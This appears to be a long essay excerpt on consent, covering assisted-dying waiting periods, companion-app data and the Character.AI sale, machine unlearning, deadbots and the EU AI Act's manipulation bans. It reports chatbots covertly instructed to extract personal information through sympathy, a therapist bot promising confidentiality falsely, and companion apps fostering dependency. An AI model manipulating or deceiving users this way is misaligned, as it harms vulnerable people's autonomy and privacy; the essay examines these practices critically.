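Oregon's law, in force since 1997, is the oldest of its kind in the United States. FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 127 § 127.840* gives the current text, which requires a spoken request, a written one, and a second spoken request at least 15 days after the first. California cut the same 15-day wait to 48 hours in January 2022, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Important Updates*. The state also dropped a written statement that patients signed shortly before dying. In both states patients take the lethal drug themselves, which works as a final confirmation even without a form.

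Canadian law has two tracks for medical assistance in dying (MAID). A person whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable makes a written request, and since 2021 there has been no minimum wait. For everyone else, the assessment must take at least 90 days. In both cases, the person must normally consent again immediately before receiving MAID.

The Australian state of Victoria requires a first request, a written declaration and a final request. It also forbids health practitioners from raising the subject with a patient. In November 2025, Parliament voted to relax this ban, but the Victorian Department of Health's *Health practitioners information on voluntary assisted dying* states that the old law applies until April 2027.

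| | Oregon | California | Canada | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Two spoken, one written | Two spoken, one written | One written, then consent immediately before | First request, written declaration, final request |
| Minimum wait | 15 days | 48 hours | None if death is near, otherwise 90 days | Nine days |
| Exception to the wait | Patient likely to die sooner | None | 90 days can be shorter if the person is about to lose capacity | Patient likely to die sooner |
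| May a doctor raise it first? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Alberta has voted to forbid it | No, until April 2027 |

### Why legislators shortened the waits

Canada's original 2016 law required ten days between the request and medical assistance in dying (MAID), though doctors could shorten the wait if death or loss of capacity was imminent. The justice minister told Parliament that the wait caused suffering, that people had usually decided before it began, and that some refused pain medication to stay capable of giving final consent (openparliament.ca, 2020). The Department of Justice Canada had heard the same from doctors and other experts at its round tables.

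This testimony comes from people who had seen patients suffer, and it deserves weight, but nobody counted the cases. Patients also refused pain relief for two reasons, the wait and the requirement of final consent. In 2021 Parliament removed the wait and let some patients waive final consent, though the waiver alone might have been enough for some of them.

Supporters of California's change cited research at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, and said that about a third of the patients who asked for assisted dying died before the 15-day wait ended. A figure of that size is plausible if people ask very late. If half of those who ask would die of their illness within 30 days, with the same risk each day, 29% would die during a 15-day wait and about 5% during a 48-hour wait. If half would die within 180 days, only 6% would die during the 15-day wait.

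Oregon instead exempts patients whom the doctor expects to die before the waiting period ends. They can skip the rest of it but must still make every request. This spares the dying without hurrying anyone else, but only if doctors can tell who is dying, and they often can't. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont found in 2000 that doctors referring patients to hospices in Chicago overestimated the patients' survival by a factor of about five, so an exemption will miss many of the people it is for. In 2025 Oregon legislators considered cutting the waiting period to seven days for everyone. The Lund Report's *Senators hear passionate arguments over how terminally ill patients end their lives* (2025) records that critics, including the Oregon Medical Association, said the changes would rush the process. The amendment did not pass.

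National figures from Canada make the effect of the ten-day wait look smaller than the testimony suggests. In 2019, with the wait in force, 15% of the 7,336 people who made written requests died of something else first and just under 4% withdrew. In 2024, doctors and nurse practitioners carried out 16,499 of 22,535 requests, according to Health Canada data reported by the Western Standard. About 18% of those who asked died first and 3% withdrew, so the share who died first did not fall after Parliament removed the wait. Some people probably ask in the last days of life, when any assessment is too slow, and others may get approval for reassurance and never set a date. The comparison is rough because the law had also changed in other ways by 2024.

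A withdrawal rate of 3% may understate how many people change their minds, because a woman who has doubts, puts off choosing a date and dies of her cancer counts as a death, not a withdrawal. In Oregon, about a third of the people whose requests doctors grant never have an assisted death.

People change their minds much more often at an earlier stage. Ezekiel Emanuel and two colleagues interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans in a study published in 2000. About one in ten had seriously considered assisted dying for themselves. A few months later, half of these patients had changed their minds, and nearly as many others had begun to consider it. People who make a formal request are presumably more settled than people who are thinking about it, but a rule that treated the first remark as a request would apply to many people who were still undecided.

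What happens during the wait also matters. In a survey of Oregon doctors published the same year, Linda Ganzini and colleagues found that 46% of patients who received a substantial intervention, such as better pain control or referral to a hospice, changed their minds, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The doctors chose whom to help, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding suggests that a two-week wait without such help is a poor safeguard.

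Canada's rules come closer to making use of the 90-day assessment period. The practitioners must discuss ways of relieving the person's suffering, offer consultations with people who provide them, and agree that the person has seriously considered them. But an offer of disability support is not much help if the waiting list is a year long. The CMPA, which advises Canadian doctors on legal matters, says the 90 days start when the first assessment begins and can be shortened if the patient is about to lose capacity.

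### Whether a doctor may mention it first

In 2022 a Canadian veteran who had sought help for post-traumatic stress complained that a caseworker at the veterans' department had brought up MAID without being asked. The department apologised, and later found that the same employee had discussed it with three other veterans. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-260* (2026), now before Parliament, would make it an offence for certain people to start such a discussion. Openparliament.ca describes the bill as aimed at government employees.

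People who favour a ban on doctors raising assisted dying think a doctor's suggestion can never be mere information, because patients read meaning into what a doctor chooses to mention. A man in despair may hear that the doctor has given up on him, or agrees that his life is no longer worth living. Disability organisations have a particular reason to worry about this. LawNow's *Bill 18 Alberta pushes back against MAID expansion* quotes Inclusion Alberta's chief executive as saying that offering medical assistance in dying (MAID) to disabled people who are not dying "reinforces dangerous stereotypes about the worth of their lives".

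Their opponents reply that a person cannot ask for something they have never heard of. Consent to any treatment is supposed to depend on knowing the alternatives, and a doctor who leaves one out also influences the choice. They argue that silence is unfair too, because a retired lawyer will find out about the option himself, while a patient who speaks little English may not. A woman who tells her doctor that she has had enough might want assisted dying, an end to chemotherapy, or better pain relief. In Victoria, her doctor may ask what she means but cannot mention assisted dying unless she does so first. *Major step to remove GP 'gag clause'* (Burge, 2025) quotes Anita Muñoz, who chairs the Victorian branch of the general practitioners' college, as saying that lifting the ban would have "such a meaningful impact".

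Defenders of a ban can reasonably reply that public information can cure ignorance without singling out a patient, whereas a doctor cannot take back a suggestion. Alberta has made that argument hard to use. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Safeguards for Last Resort Termination of Life Act* (2026), which takes effect on proclamation, stops health professionals from giving information about MAID unless the patient asks on their own initiative, and also from displaying it publicly in health care facilities, so patients must first learn of MAID elsewhere. The mandatory penalties are also odd, because the later ones would mean little to a doctor who neither assesses for nor provides MAID. A first finding requires retraining, a second bars the doctor from assessing for or providing MAID for 30 days, and a third bars them permanently.

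From April 2027, by contrast, Victoria will let doctors and some other registered practitioners raise assisted dying during a discussion about end-of-life care, according to the Premier of Victoria's *A Vote For Compassion And Dignity As VAD Laws Pass* (2025). Theophanous (2025), a member of parliament who supports end-of-life choice, warned in the speech *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* about extending this permission beyond medical specialists and nurse practitioners, because other practitioners differ in experience and in where they work. In Western Australia, a doctor who raises assisted dying must explain treatment and palliative care in the same conversation.

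The compromise seems better than either a ban or no restriction. It would be better still to tell every patient with a given diagnosis about all the options in the same words, since nobody could then take the mention as a judgment about their own life. Neither side has much evidence of how patients react, but researchers could study this in Victoria before and after April 2027.

California has a narrower rule, which lets doctors raise assisted dying first but not insurers, who would save money if the patient chose it. Insurers may tell a patient that assisted dying is available only if the patient asks, or the doctor asks at the patient's request, and they may never include that information in the same message as a refusal of treatment. Oregon's public health plan had combined the two in 2008, when it wrote to Barbara Wagner, who had lung cancer, refusing to pay for a new drug and listing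 assisted dying among the things it would cover.

### Agreeing now for later

Audrey Parker, a Canadian woman with advanced breast cancer, died with medical assistance on 1 November 2018. She had wanted to live until Christmas, but the law required her to consent again just before the procedure, and she was afraid that the cancer would take away her capacity to consent by then. The requirement was meant to protect her, but it led her to die weeks earlier than she wanted.

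The waiver of final consent, added in 2021, was a response to her case. An approved patient whose death is near and who risks losing capacity can agree in writing to receive MAID on or before a named day. The Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* says the aim is to stop people choosing an earlier date out of fear. After losing capacity, the patient can still invalidate the agreement and stop the procedure by showing refusal or resistance through words, sounds or gestures. Reflexes, such as flinching at a touch, don't count as refusal.

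In an advance request, a man with early Alzheimer's disease would describe the circumstances in which he wants to die, perhaps years before they arise. Quebec has allowed such requests since October 2024 and had registered 3,463 by 4 October 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) announced a federal bill, C-41, that would let other provinces allow them too. Alberta's act rules out advance requests but not the short waiver.

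Catherine Ferrier, a Montreal geriatrician who opposes all assisted dying, told The Canadian Press that requesting it in advance means predicting how bad an unfamiliar condition will be, and "there's a lot of assumptions there". People often misjudge how they will feel about an illness or disability. Laurent Boisvert, a Quebec doctor who provides assisted dying, replied that a person can truly consent only while capable, so the early answer is the real one. He said patients feel great relief once the papers are complete, and that he tells them, "now you forget that and have fun".

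The hardest case is someone who asked in advance to die once she could no longer recognise her children, and who now can't recognise them but seems content. Samir Sinha, a Toronto geriatrician who sat on an expert panel on the question, said these are the cases "where I get nervous". Philosophers have argued about a similar woman, Margo, since the 1990s. She had Alzheimer's disease and spent her days happily, painting the same picture and reading a novel in no particular order. Ronald Dworkin held that the view a person formed of her whole life, while she was still able to, should govern what happens to her later. Rebecca Dresser answered that Margo's present pleasures are real, and that the younger Margo could not have known how they would feel.

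Bill C-41 would require the patient to be suffering intolerably at the time, even if every condition in her request has been met. This appears to protect Margo, but Boisvert regards the loss of what the patient used to value as "the real suffering", however happy she seems, and a doctor who agreed with him could reach the opposite result under the same words. Signs of resistance also need interpreting. Magennis and Carlson (2026) explain in *Breaking down Bill C-41* that Quebec tells doctors to respect such signs but allows a clinical assessment of whether a gesture really is a refusal. They support access and worry instead that some requests would go unnoticed, because the bill does not make anyone responsible for telling doctors that a request exists or require doctors to check the register.

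The waiver is easier to defend than the advance request because the patient is already ill in the way she describes, has been assessed, and names a day not far off. Unlike her, the man with early Alzheimer's is mostly making a forecast rather than a decision. The strongest argument for letting him make the request is that his forecast may still be the best evidence anyone will ever have of what he wants.

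None of this supports a company that wants the widow's final answer on the morning her husband dies, because she will soon be better able to decide.

### Leaving the first word to the person

Victoria's ban and California's rule for insurers govern who may raise the subject, whereas most rules on consent govern what the asker says. A similar rule could let the company's chatbot explain how to erase recordings if the widow asks, but forbid it to bring up the idea. An investigator could check from the transcript who raised the idea more easily than judge whether the widow felt pressured.

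A rule against raising an option is worth having only where the person loses little by not hearing about it. A ban on raising organ donation would lead to deaths, whereas the widow loses nothing if nobody tells her that she could give up her husband's voice.

A clever asker could also get round a ban on raising the subject first, as CelestAI did when it waited for Lars to ask for the change to his mind. A chatbot might remark that many bereaved people find old recordings painful, and then wait for the request. Victoria's law covers this for doctors by also forbidding them to suggest assisted dying "in substance", whatever words they use. A rule for chatbots would need to be as broad, and whoever enforced it would have to read the conversations that came before the request.

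## Personal data that cannot be taken back

Enforcing such a rule requires a record of what the chatbot and the user wrote, but a company that keeps this record can also sell it. In October 2026, the company behind Character.AI, one of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, filed for bankruptcy. By December, the company had found a buyer for the app and the chat histories of millions of people, some of whom had written to the app about wanting to die.

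### The Character.AI sale

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company's bankruptcy began in a Delaware court on 12 October. In November the company picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as lead bidder, one day after that firm was formed. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

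The November contract depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). In the contract, the buyer made no commitment about privacy after the sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, complaining among other things that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). At the states' urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on privacy (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

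On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. It also denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying the chats are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

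Much of the dispute is about whether users have already agreed to the transfer. The company argues that its privacy policy permits it. The states reply that the same policy told users "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. American bankruptcy law can allow a sale that a company's policy forbids if an ombudsman has been appointed and the judge finds no sign that the sale would break other laws.

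A judge can decide what the policy permits without deciding whether anyone gave valid consent. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a therapist character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Suppose a man read that sentence and then wrote about killing himself. Even if a clause he had accepted a year earlier allowed his data to be transferred to a future owner, he was not informed about what mattered most to him as he typed, which was whether his words would stay private.

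The company has a reasonable argument for moving the chats, because some users are attached to their characters and would be upset to lose years of conversation. If the buyer could take only the chats of people who replied to an email, it would have to leave behind the chats of everyone who missed it. But the buyer could take over the accounts and keep each history locked until its owner signs in and agrees to the new terms. If the owner never came back, the buyer would delete the chats after, say, a year and several warnings. This would protect people who have left the app without requiring them to do anything, and current users would need only a minute to agree.

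Many people want to leave when a company changes hands. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025. By June, about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15% of the total, had asked it to delete their data. The nonprofit that bought it, led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki, promised to keep honouring such requests. The other 85% may have been content or never heard the news.

### What withdrawing can still do

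The right to withdraw was designed to let people stop experiments on their bodies. *The evolution of withdrawal* traces it to the Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors. The Code let a subject end an experiment only if continuing "seems to him impossible", a condition that later codes dropped.

A person who walks out of a laboratory escapes most of the danger there, but information about them stays behind. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases and stores of tissue, lets people withdraw identifiable data at any time. As *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* notes, withdrawal applies only to future use, so how much it can achieve depends on what has already happened to the data.

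| What has happened to a chat | What withdrawing can still achieve |
|---|---|
| The company has stored it | The company can stop using it and delete its copies |
| The company has shared it | Recipients can delete it too, if the company can find them and they cooperate |
| Someone has stripped out the identity | Usually nothing, because nobody can tell which chat to remove |
| Someone has published it or used it in research | Later uses can stop, but the publication remains |
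| A developer has trained a model on it | Deleting the chat leaves the model as it was |

The middle rows follow the limits that *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* describes for research data. One of these limits is that removing people's names protects their privacy but also leaves them unable to withdraw their data. Even with names removed, a long conversation is hard to anonymise, because a friend of the widow's could recognise her from her husband's pet name for her and the date he died.

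Withdrawal can be partial. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* compares long-running studies that let people stop further contact, stop both contact and the linking of their records to other sources, or forbid any further use of their data. A companion app could offer similar choices. A user might want the company to stop training models on her chats but still be able to reread them.

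When someone withdraws from a clinical trial, researchers usually keep the data they have already collected. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of a novel dialogical therapy* is the plan for a trial with people who hear distressing voices. Participants learn before they consent that the researchers will keep any data collected before a withdrawal. American rules for drug trials require researchers to keep such data, and the EU's regulation on clinical trials allows it. The reason is mostly safety. Suppose 100 people take a drug, 20 develop a severe rash, and 15 of those 20 leave. If the researchers deleted those 15 people's data, the trial would report 5 rashes among 85 people, or about 6%, when the true figure was 20%.

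There is good reason to keep a record of a patient's rash after the patient leaves a drug trial, because without it others might take a dangerous drug. That reason doesn't apply to most commercial uses of a chat. If a widower asks a companion app to delete a year of conversations, deleting them won't expose anyone to that risk.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers withdrawal outside research. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, requires the company to tell them so beforehand, and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. If the widow agreed by pressing one button, the company could not make her post a letter to change her mind. Once she withdrew, it would normally have to erase the data if it had no other legal ground for keeping them. It would also have to tell anyone it had shared the data with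 about the erasure, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

The article has two important gaps. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, so a company that acts quickly can do most of what it wanted before she reconsiders. A company may also claim a ground other than consent, such as needing the data to provide the service she signed up for, and then she has no consent to withdraw. The rules are stricter for information about health or sex lives, for which the company will often need explicit consent.

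Deletion is also difficult to enforce, because users cannot see a company's servers. Officials travelled to Germany to watch the Kenyan iris scans being deleted. *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), a paper on European stores of human tissue, asks in its subtitle whether the right is "a weak right wrapped in empty promises".

Training a model on a chat spreads the chat's influence over billions of numbers, so the model contains no file of the chat to delete. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the chat, which may cost millions of dollars for a large model. Machine unlearning aims for nearly the same result at lower cost, usually through extra training that makes the model stop producing the material. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that models kept about 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The figure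 rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models, as developers often do to save memory. Google instead tried to limit such influence from the start with VaultGemma, a small model it released in September 2025 and trained so that no single passage could affect it much. But Google says such methods produce models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. In 2026, a company's promise to delete someone's chats therefore does not by itself cover models it has already trained on them.

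Regulators can go further and order a company to destroy the model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America cited model deletion when it warned the judge in the Character.AI case that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. Destroying a model is a severe penalty, and a court is unlikely to impose it just because one grieving man has changed his mind. It is more useful as a threat that makes companies ask for proper consent before they train.

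### Whether the right can be given up

A company that wants certainty may ask people to give up their right to withdraw. Research ethics treats that right as inalienable. Participants can go through a whole study without using it, but even if they agree in advance to give it up, others still may not override it.

The philosopher Eric Chwang argues in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* that participants should sometimes be able to waive their right to withdraw. He thinks we should presume that people can give up their rights, because letting them do so is not illegitimately coercive and the usual paternalistic reasons for stopping them fail. He considers whether possible exploitation, researchers' intimate access to the body, or irreversibility makes research an exception, and concludes that none of these justifies an inalienable right.

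Studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers give his view some support. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that a volunteer who leaves after infection with certain pathogens may endanger himself and others. If he promised beforehand to stay in the unit until he was no longer contagious, that promise should probably carry some weight.

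Alan Wertheimer, whose account of exploitation came up in David's case, also considered what the right to withdraw is for. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2011) argues that it should protect participants who know less than the researchers, who cannot hedge against a bad outcome, who face inherent uncertainty, and whose bodies the research may invade in ways they did not foresee. The right also helps the public trust research. If these are the reasons for the right, it should matter less where they are weak, so some exceptions could be justified.

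Passive follow-up is a plausible case for not letting participants withdraw. Researchers check a former participant's medical records without touching him or taking up his time. *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (Capell and Wynia, 2021) argues that researchers may make such follow-up compulsory if they disclose this before people join. Results are more reliable when researchers know what happened to everyone, and a person who dislikes the condition can decline to take part.

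Terrance McConnell defended the traditional view in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010). The best practical reason to agree with him is that a right nobody can waive protects people without anyone having to judge their state of mind. If waivers are allowed, researchers have a reason to ask for one whenever a withdrawal would be inconvenient, and the people least able to resist will probably sign most often.

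A man ticks a box giving up any right to have his conversation deleted, then writes to a therapist character at two in the morning that he wants to die. Chwang's argument shows at most that people can sometimes give up this right, which does not make his waiver valid. A person still has to be capable, informed and free enough when giving it up. This man is desperate to talk to someone, and he cannot know who will own the company in five years.

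Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons apply well to him, although nobody has touched his body. The company knows far more than he does about what it does with chats. He can't insure himself against a stranger reading this one. The future of the data is uncertain, as Character.AI's users have discovered. Trust matters too, because people who think a company may sell what they say on their worst night will say less when they need help, or say nothing.

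McConnell's view protects him most simply, since the box would have no effect. It would also stop him from permanently giving the conversation to suicide researchers two years later, when he is well and has thought about it. That drawback seems real but small, because he can still give researchers the conversation and choose not to withdraw it, and a study of thousands of chats will survive if a few people change their minds. A waiver is most useful when one person's departure could do great harm, as with the infected volunteer, but a company with 21 million accounts loses almost nothing when one person leaves.

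Chwang is therefore probably correct that people can sometimes give up the right, but a waiver signed in a crisis, or as a condition of getting help in one, should have no effect. For companion apps, an outright ban on waivers would have nearly the same result and be much easier to enforce.

### Questions that draw out secrets

The man wrote to the character because he wanted to, but a chatbot can also be designed to get people to disclose more. Xiao Zhan, Juan Carlos Carrillo, William Seymour and Jose Such tested this in a randomised experiment with 502 people, published in 2025. Some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one with hidden instructions to collect personal information by asking directly, offering something useful in return, or being sympathetic. The sympathetic version validated people's feelings, told them about others with similar experiences and assured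 them of confidentiality.

The chatbots with hidden instructions got significantly more personal information from people than the ordinary ones did. Sympathy worked best, and it didn't make people feel that their privacy was at much greater risk. The researchers needed only to give instructions to language models that anyone can download.

The participants had signed up for a study and were not in crisis, so the experiment can't show how much a bereaved person would reveal. A bereaved person seems likely to reveal more, because the tactics that worked best are close to what someone grieving hopes for from a friend. The result also makes such tactics hard to ban, because a good counsellor validates feelings and promises confidentiality too. The counsellor differs in keeping the promise and having no secret use for the answers.

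A person discloses a little with every reply in such a conversation, so a waiting period before each one would be impractical. A company could instead keep the conversation on the user's own phone for a week before copying it to permanent storage, and ask separately before using it for training. A woman who wrote too much on Monday night could then delete it on Tuesday, before anyone else had it.

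### Replicas of the dead

The company wants the accountant's data to build a likeness of her dead husband, who can neither agree nor object. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, though EU countries may make their own rules, and France has let people leave instructions about their data since 2016. California requires permission for some uses of a dead person's digital likeness, but only if the person's name, voice or appearance has commercial value, so an ordinary man's voice messages fall outside that law. The couple's messages also contain her words, so under European law she would at least have rights over her half of the conversation.

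Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at the University of Cambridge, separate three roles in a 2024 paper on replicas of the dead, which they call deadbots. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the replica. The data recipient holds that data after the donor dies. The service interactant is anyone who talks to the replica. The widow is both recipient and interactant, but her husband's mother might become an interactant without having agreed to anything.

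The paper describes three invented services. In the first, a woman builds a replica of her grandmother, who never consented, and after the free trial the replica starts recommending a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a replica of herself for her eight-year-old son, and it starts to confuse him by suggesting they will soon meet in person. In the third, an elderly father secretly pays for a replica of himself to run for twenty years. One of his adult children ignores it and gets a stream of emails in his voice. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about wanting to stop. Their father's contract does not allow them to shut it down.

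Companies that offer these services ask the dying for recordings, answers to questions about their lives, and sometimes money. A woman with a month to live may have excellent reasons to agree, and she cannot wait until she feels calmer. But other people will have to live with her decision, and once she dies she cannot revise it, whether or not the contract says it is permanent.

Bereaved people face different requests. To get a talking likeness of someone who has died, they may have to hand over messages that person thought were private, pay a subscription, and agree to terms on what happens if they stop paying. A widow who cancels may feel that she is letting her husband die a second time, and a company that wants to keep her as a customer can easily use that feeling.

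Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that both the donor and the people who will talk to the replica should consent to it. They say these services should admit only adults, make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and keep replicas out of advertising. Services that recreate someone who has died should ask the customer questions such as whether the two ever discussed how the person wanted to be remembered. The researchers also want companies to have dignified ways to retire a replica, perhaps something like a digital funeral.

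Requiring the donor's consent would stop many replicas that the donor might not have minded, since few people think to leave instructions. For a private likeness that a widow makes from her husband's messages to her, it may be enough that he never objected and that those who knew him best think he would have accepted it. A company that wants to sell access to strangers or share the messages with partner firms should need his own recorded agreement. The age limit is also painful for the dying mother who made the replica for a child. She could record ordinary videos for him now and let him decide about the replica at eighteen.

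Retirement is the most valuable of these proposals because it addresses the only kind of permanence in this area that a company creates by choice. The father's two children need separate remedies. Anyone should be able to stop a replica from contacting them, immediately and without the rest of the family's agreement. Shutting the replica down is harder when one relative still finds comfort in it, so the company could suspend it for some months before deleting it, to give that relative time to say goodbye. The donor could also set an end date when agreeing. If the father had chosen one year instead of twenty, his children could have asked for more time, and neither would have had to shut the replica down.

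## Legal limits on exploiting vulnerability and on asking again

Suppose the accountant lives in Brussels, so European law applies to the company's message. Two groups of rules could protect her. The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, and several other laws limit how a company may repeat a request that someone has refused.

### Two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. Point (a) concerns manipulation and deception, and point (b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. A practice falls under either ban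 only if it meets all four of that ban's conditions.

| Condition | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| How the system works | It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
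| Effect on behaviour, intended or not | It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | It materially distorts behaviour |
| Result | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the Commission thinks authorities should read the bans narrowly.

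Neither ban requires intent. On the Commission's reading, even the phrase "purposefully manipulative" can cover a technique that no human chose. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers highly. So under the AI Act it matters much less whether developers wrote the companion apps' clinging goodbyes or training produced them. The ban could also apply to an AI pursuing its own goal, since the guidelines accept that the objective may be the system's. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken proper precautions against serious harm.

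The company would find significant harm the easiest condition to dispute. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and an authority does not have to wait for it to happen before acting. The guidelines list the factors that count, which are the harm's severity, context and scale, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Under the guidelines, irreversible harm "typically meets the threshold".

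That helps the widow's case, but permanence alone isn't enough, because deleting a shopping list is permanent too. She would have to show that losing the recordings was likely to damage her mental health or her finances. Under the guidelines, destroying property also counts as physical harm, though it is uncertain whether a voice message on a company's server is her property. The company might argue that her husband's death caused her suffering. Providers are not responsible for outside causes they could not reasonably foresee, but this company wrote to her because of the death.

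An AI may lawfully persuade people, including by appealing to their emotions, if it gives accurate information, makes its aims clear and leaves them able to decide freely. Advertising is not manipulative merely because it is personalised. In one European Commission example of persuasion, a system analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better. In an example of manipulation, a system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The second example closely resembles the single well-timed request to the man whose girlfriend has left him.

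### Whether the bans reach grief

The widow does not seem to fit the list in point (b), which covers age, disability and a "specific" social or economic situation. She is forty-six, has no disability and earns a good salary. Under section 3.3.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, a "specific" situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. Some temporary circumstances may count, including unemployment, debt and migration status. But the guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness", because anyone may experience them.

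"Grievances" normally means complaints, so it may be a slip for "grief" here. Either way, on the Commission's reading, point (b) doesn't cover grief or panic, because anyone may also experience those.

The Commission's reason is weak, because anyone can lose a job or fall into debt too. A better reason is that the legislators wrote "social or economic" and did not add "emotional". A court could still take a wider view than the Commission. Widowhood is a legal status with economic consequences, and a woman who had lived on her husband's income could reasonably argue that she was in a specific economic situation. The accountant, who has her own salary, would have a much weaker case, even with the joint account frozen.

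The list also protects some bereaved people but not others who seem to need it more. Point (b) covers a seventeen-year-old whose father has just died, because of his age. It may cover a woman whose grief has become a lasting mental disorder, because disability includes long-term mental impairments. It does not cover the accountant on the first morning, when she is least able to judge the offer. The layered view of vulnerability would include all three.

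Point (a) fills part of this gap. The European Commission says that exploiting loneliness may fall under it, and its description of manipulative techniques includes those that use "situational factors" to make someone easier to influence. If the manipulation is personalised, an authority may consider its effect on that particular person, not only on an average one. So the company's calculated use of the husband's pet name probably qualifies.

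But point (a) applies only when such a technique is used, while point (b) covers exploitation by any means. Suppose the company writes, "We are contacting you today because your husband has died, and we would like permanent rights to his recordings." The company has hidden nothing and told no lies. The Act can cover influence that a person notices but cannot resist, though it would be hard to prove that one plain question had that effect. Point (a) therefore covers many cases where a company uses grief covertly, and probably few where it does so openly.

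Tegan Cohen criticised the Act in 2023, when it was still a draft and its list of vulnerabilities named only age and disability. Her point about machine learning and individual weak points suggests why any such list will miss many vulnerabilities. Software can discover that a particular man spends carelessly after speaking to his daughter, and it can exploit this whether or not he belongs to a listed group. Legislators later added social and economic situations, deceptive techniques and financial harm, and extended the bans to unintended effects. The final Act is clearly better, but point (b) still depends on a list.

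A 2026 report by DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, reaches a similar conclusion about companion apps. It notes that point (b) leaves out lonely people, although companion apps probably target them more than anyone else. The researchers also tested three products using profiles of vulnerable users. Replika had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency, Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content, and Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young people but still raised concerns.

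The report argues that the design of companion apps violates point (a), which seems too broad. One of the Commission's examples is a humanlike companion that keeps users more engaged and is still lawful, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC are more convincing when they say that the threshold of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. Formally, the threshold includes it, and the guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes people dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But that is an extreme case, and psychological harm is harder to measure, according to the guidelines. A woman who simply misses a voice for twenty years might struggle to prove significant harm. The two organisations want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm, and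 they want liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case.

Legislators can add to Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, adds a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

### Rules on repeated requests

The AI Act doesn't limit how many times an AI may ask. Limits on repeated requests come instead from platform, privacy and consumer laws, which bind different companies.

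| Law | Who must obey | Limit on asking again | Whether it covers a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | No fixed interval | Rarely, because a private chat is not published |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | Very large "gatekeepers" chosen by the Commission | No more than one repeat in a year | Only if a gatekeeper wants the data for certain uses |
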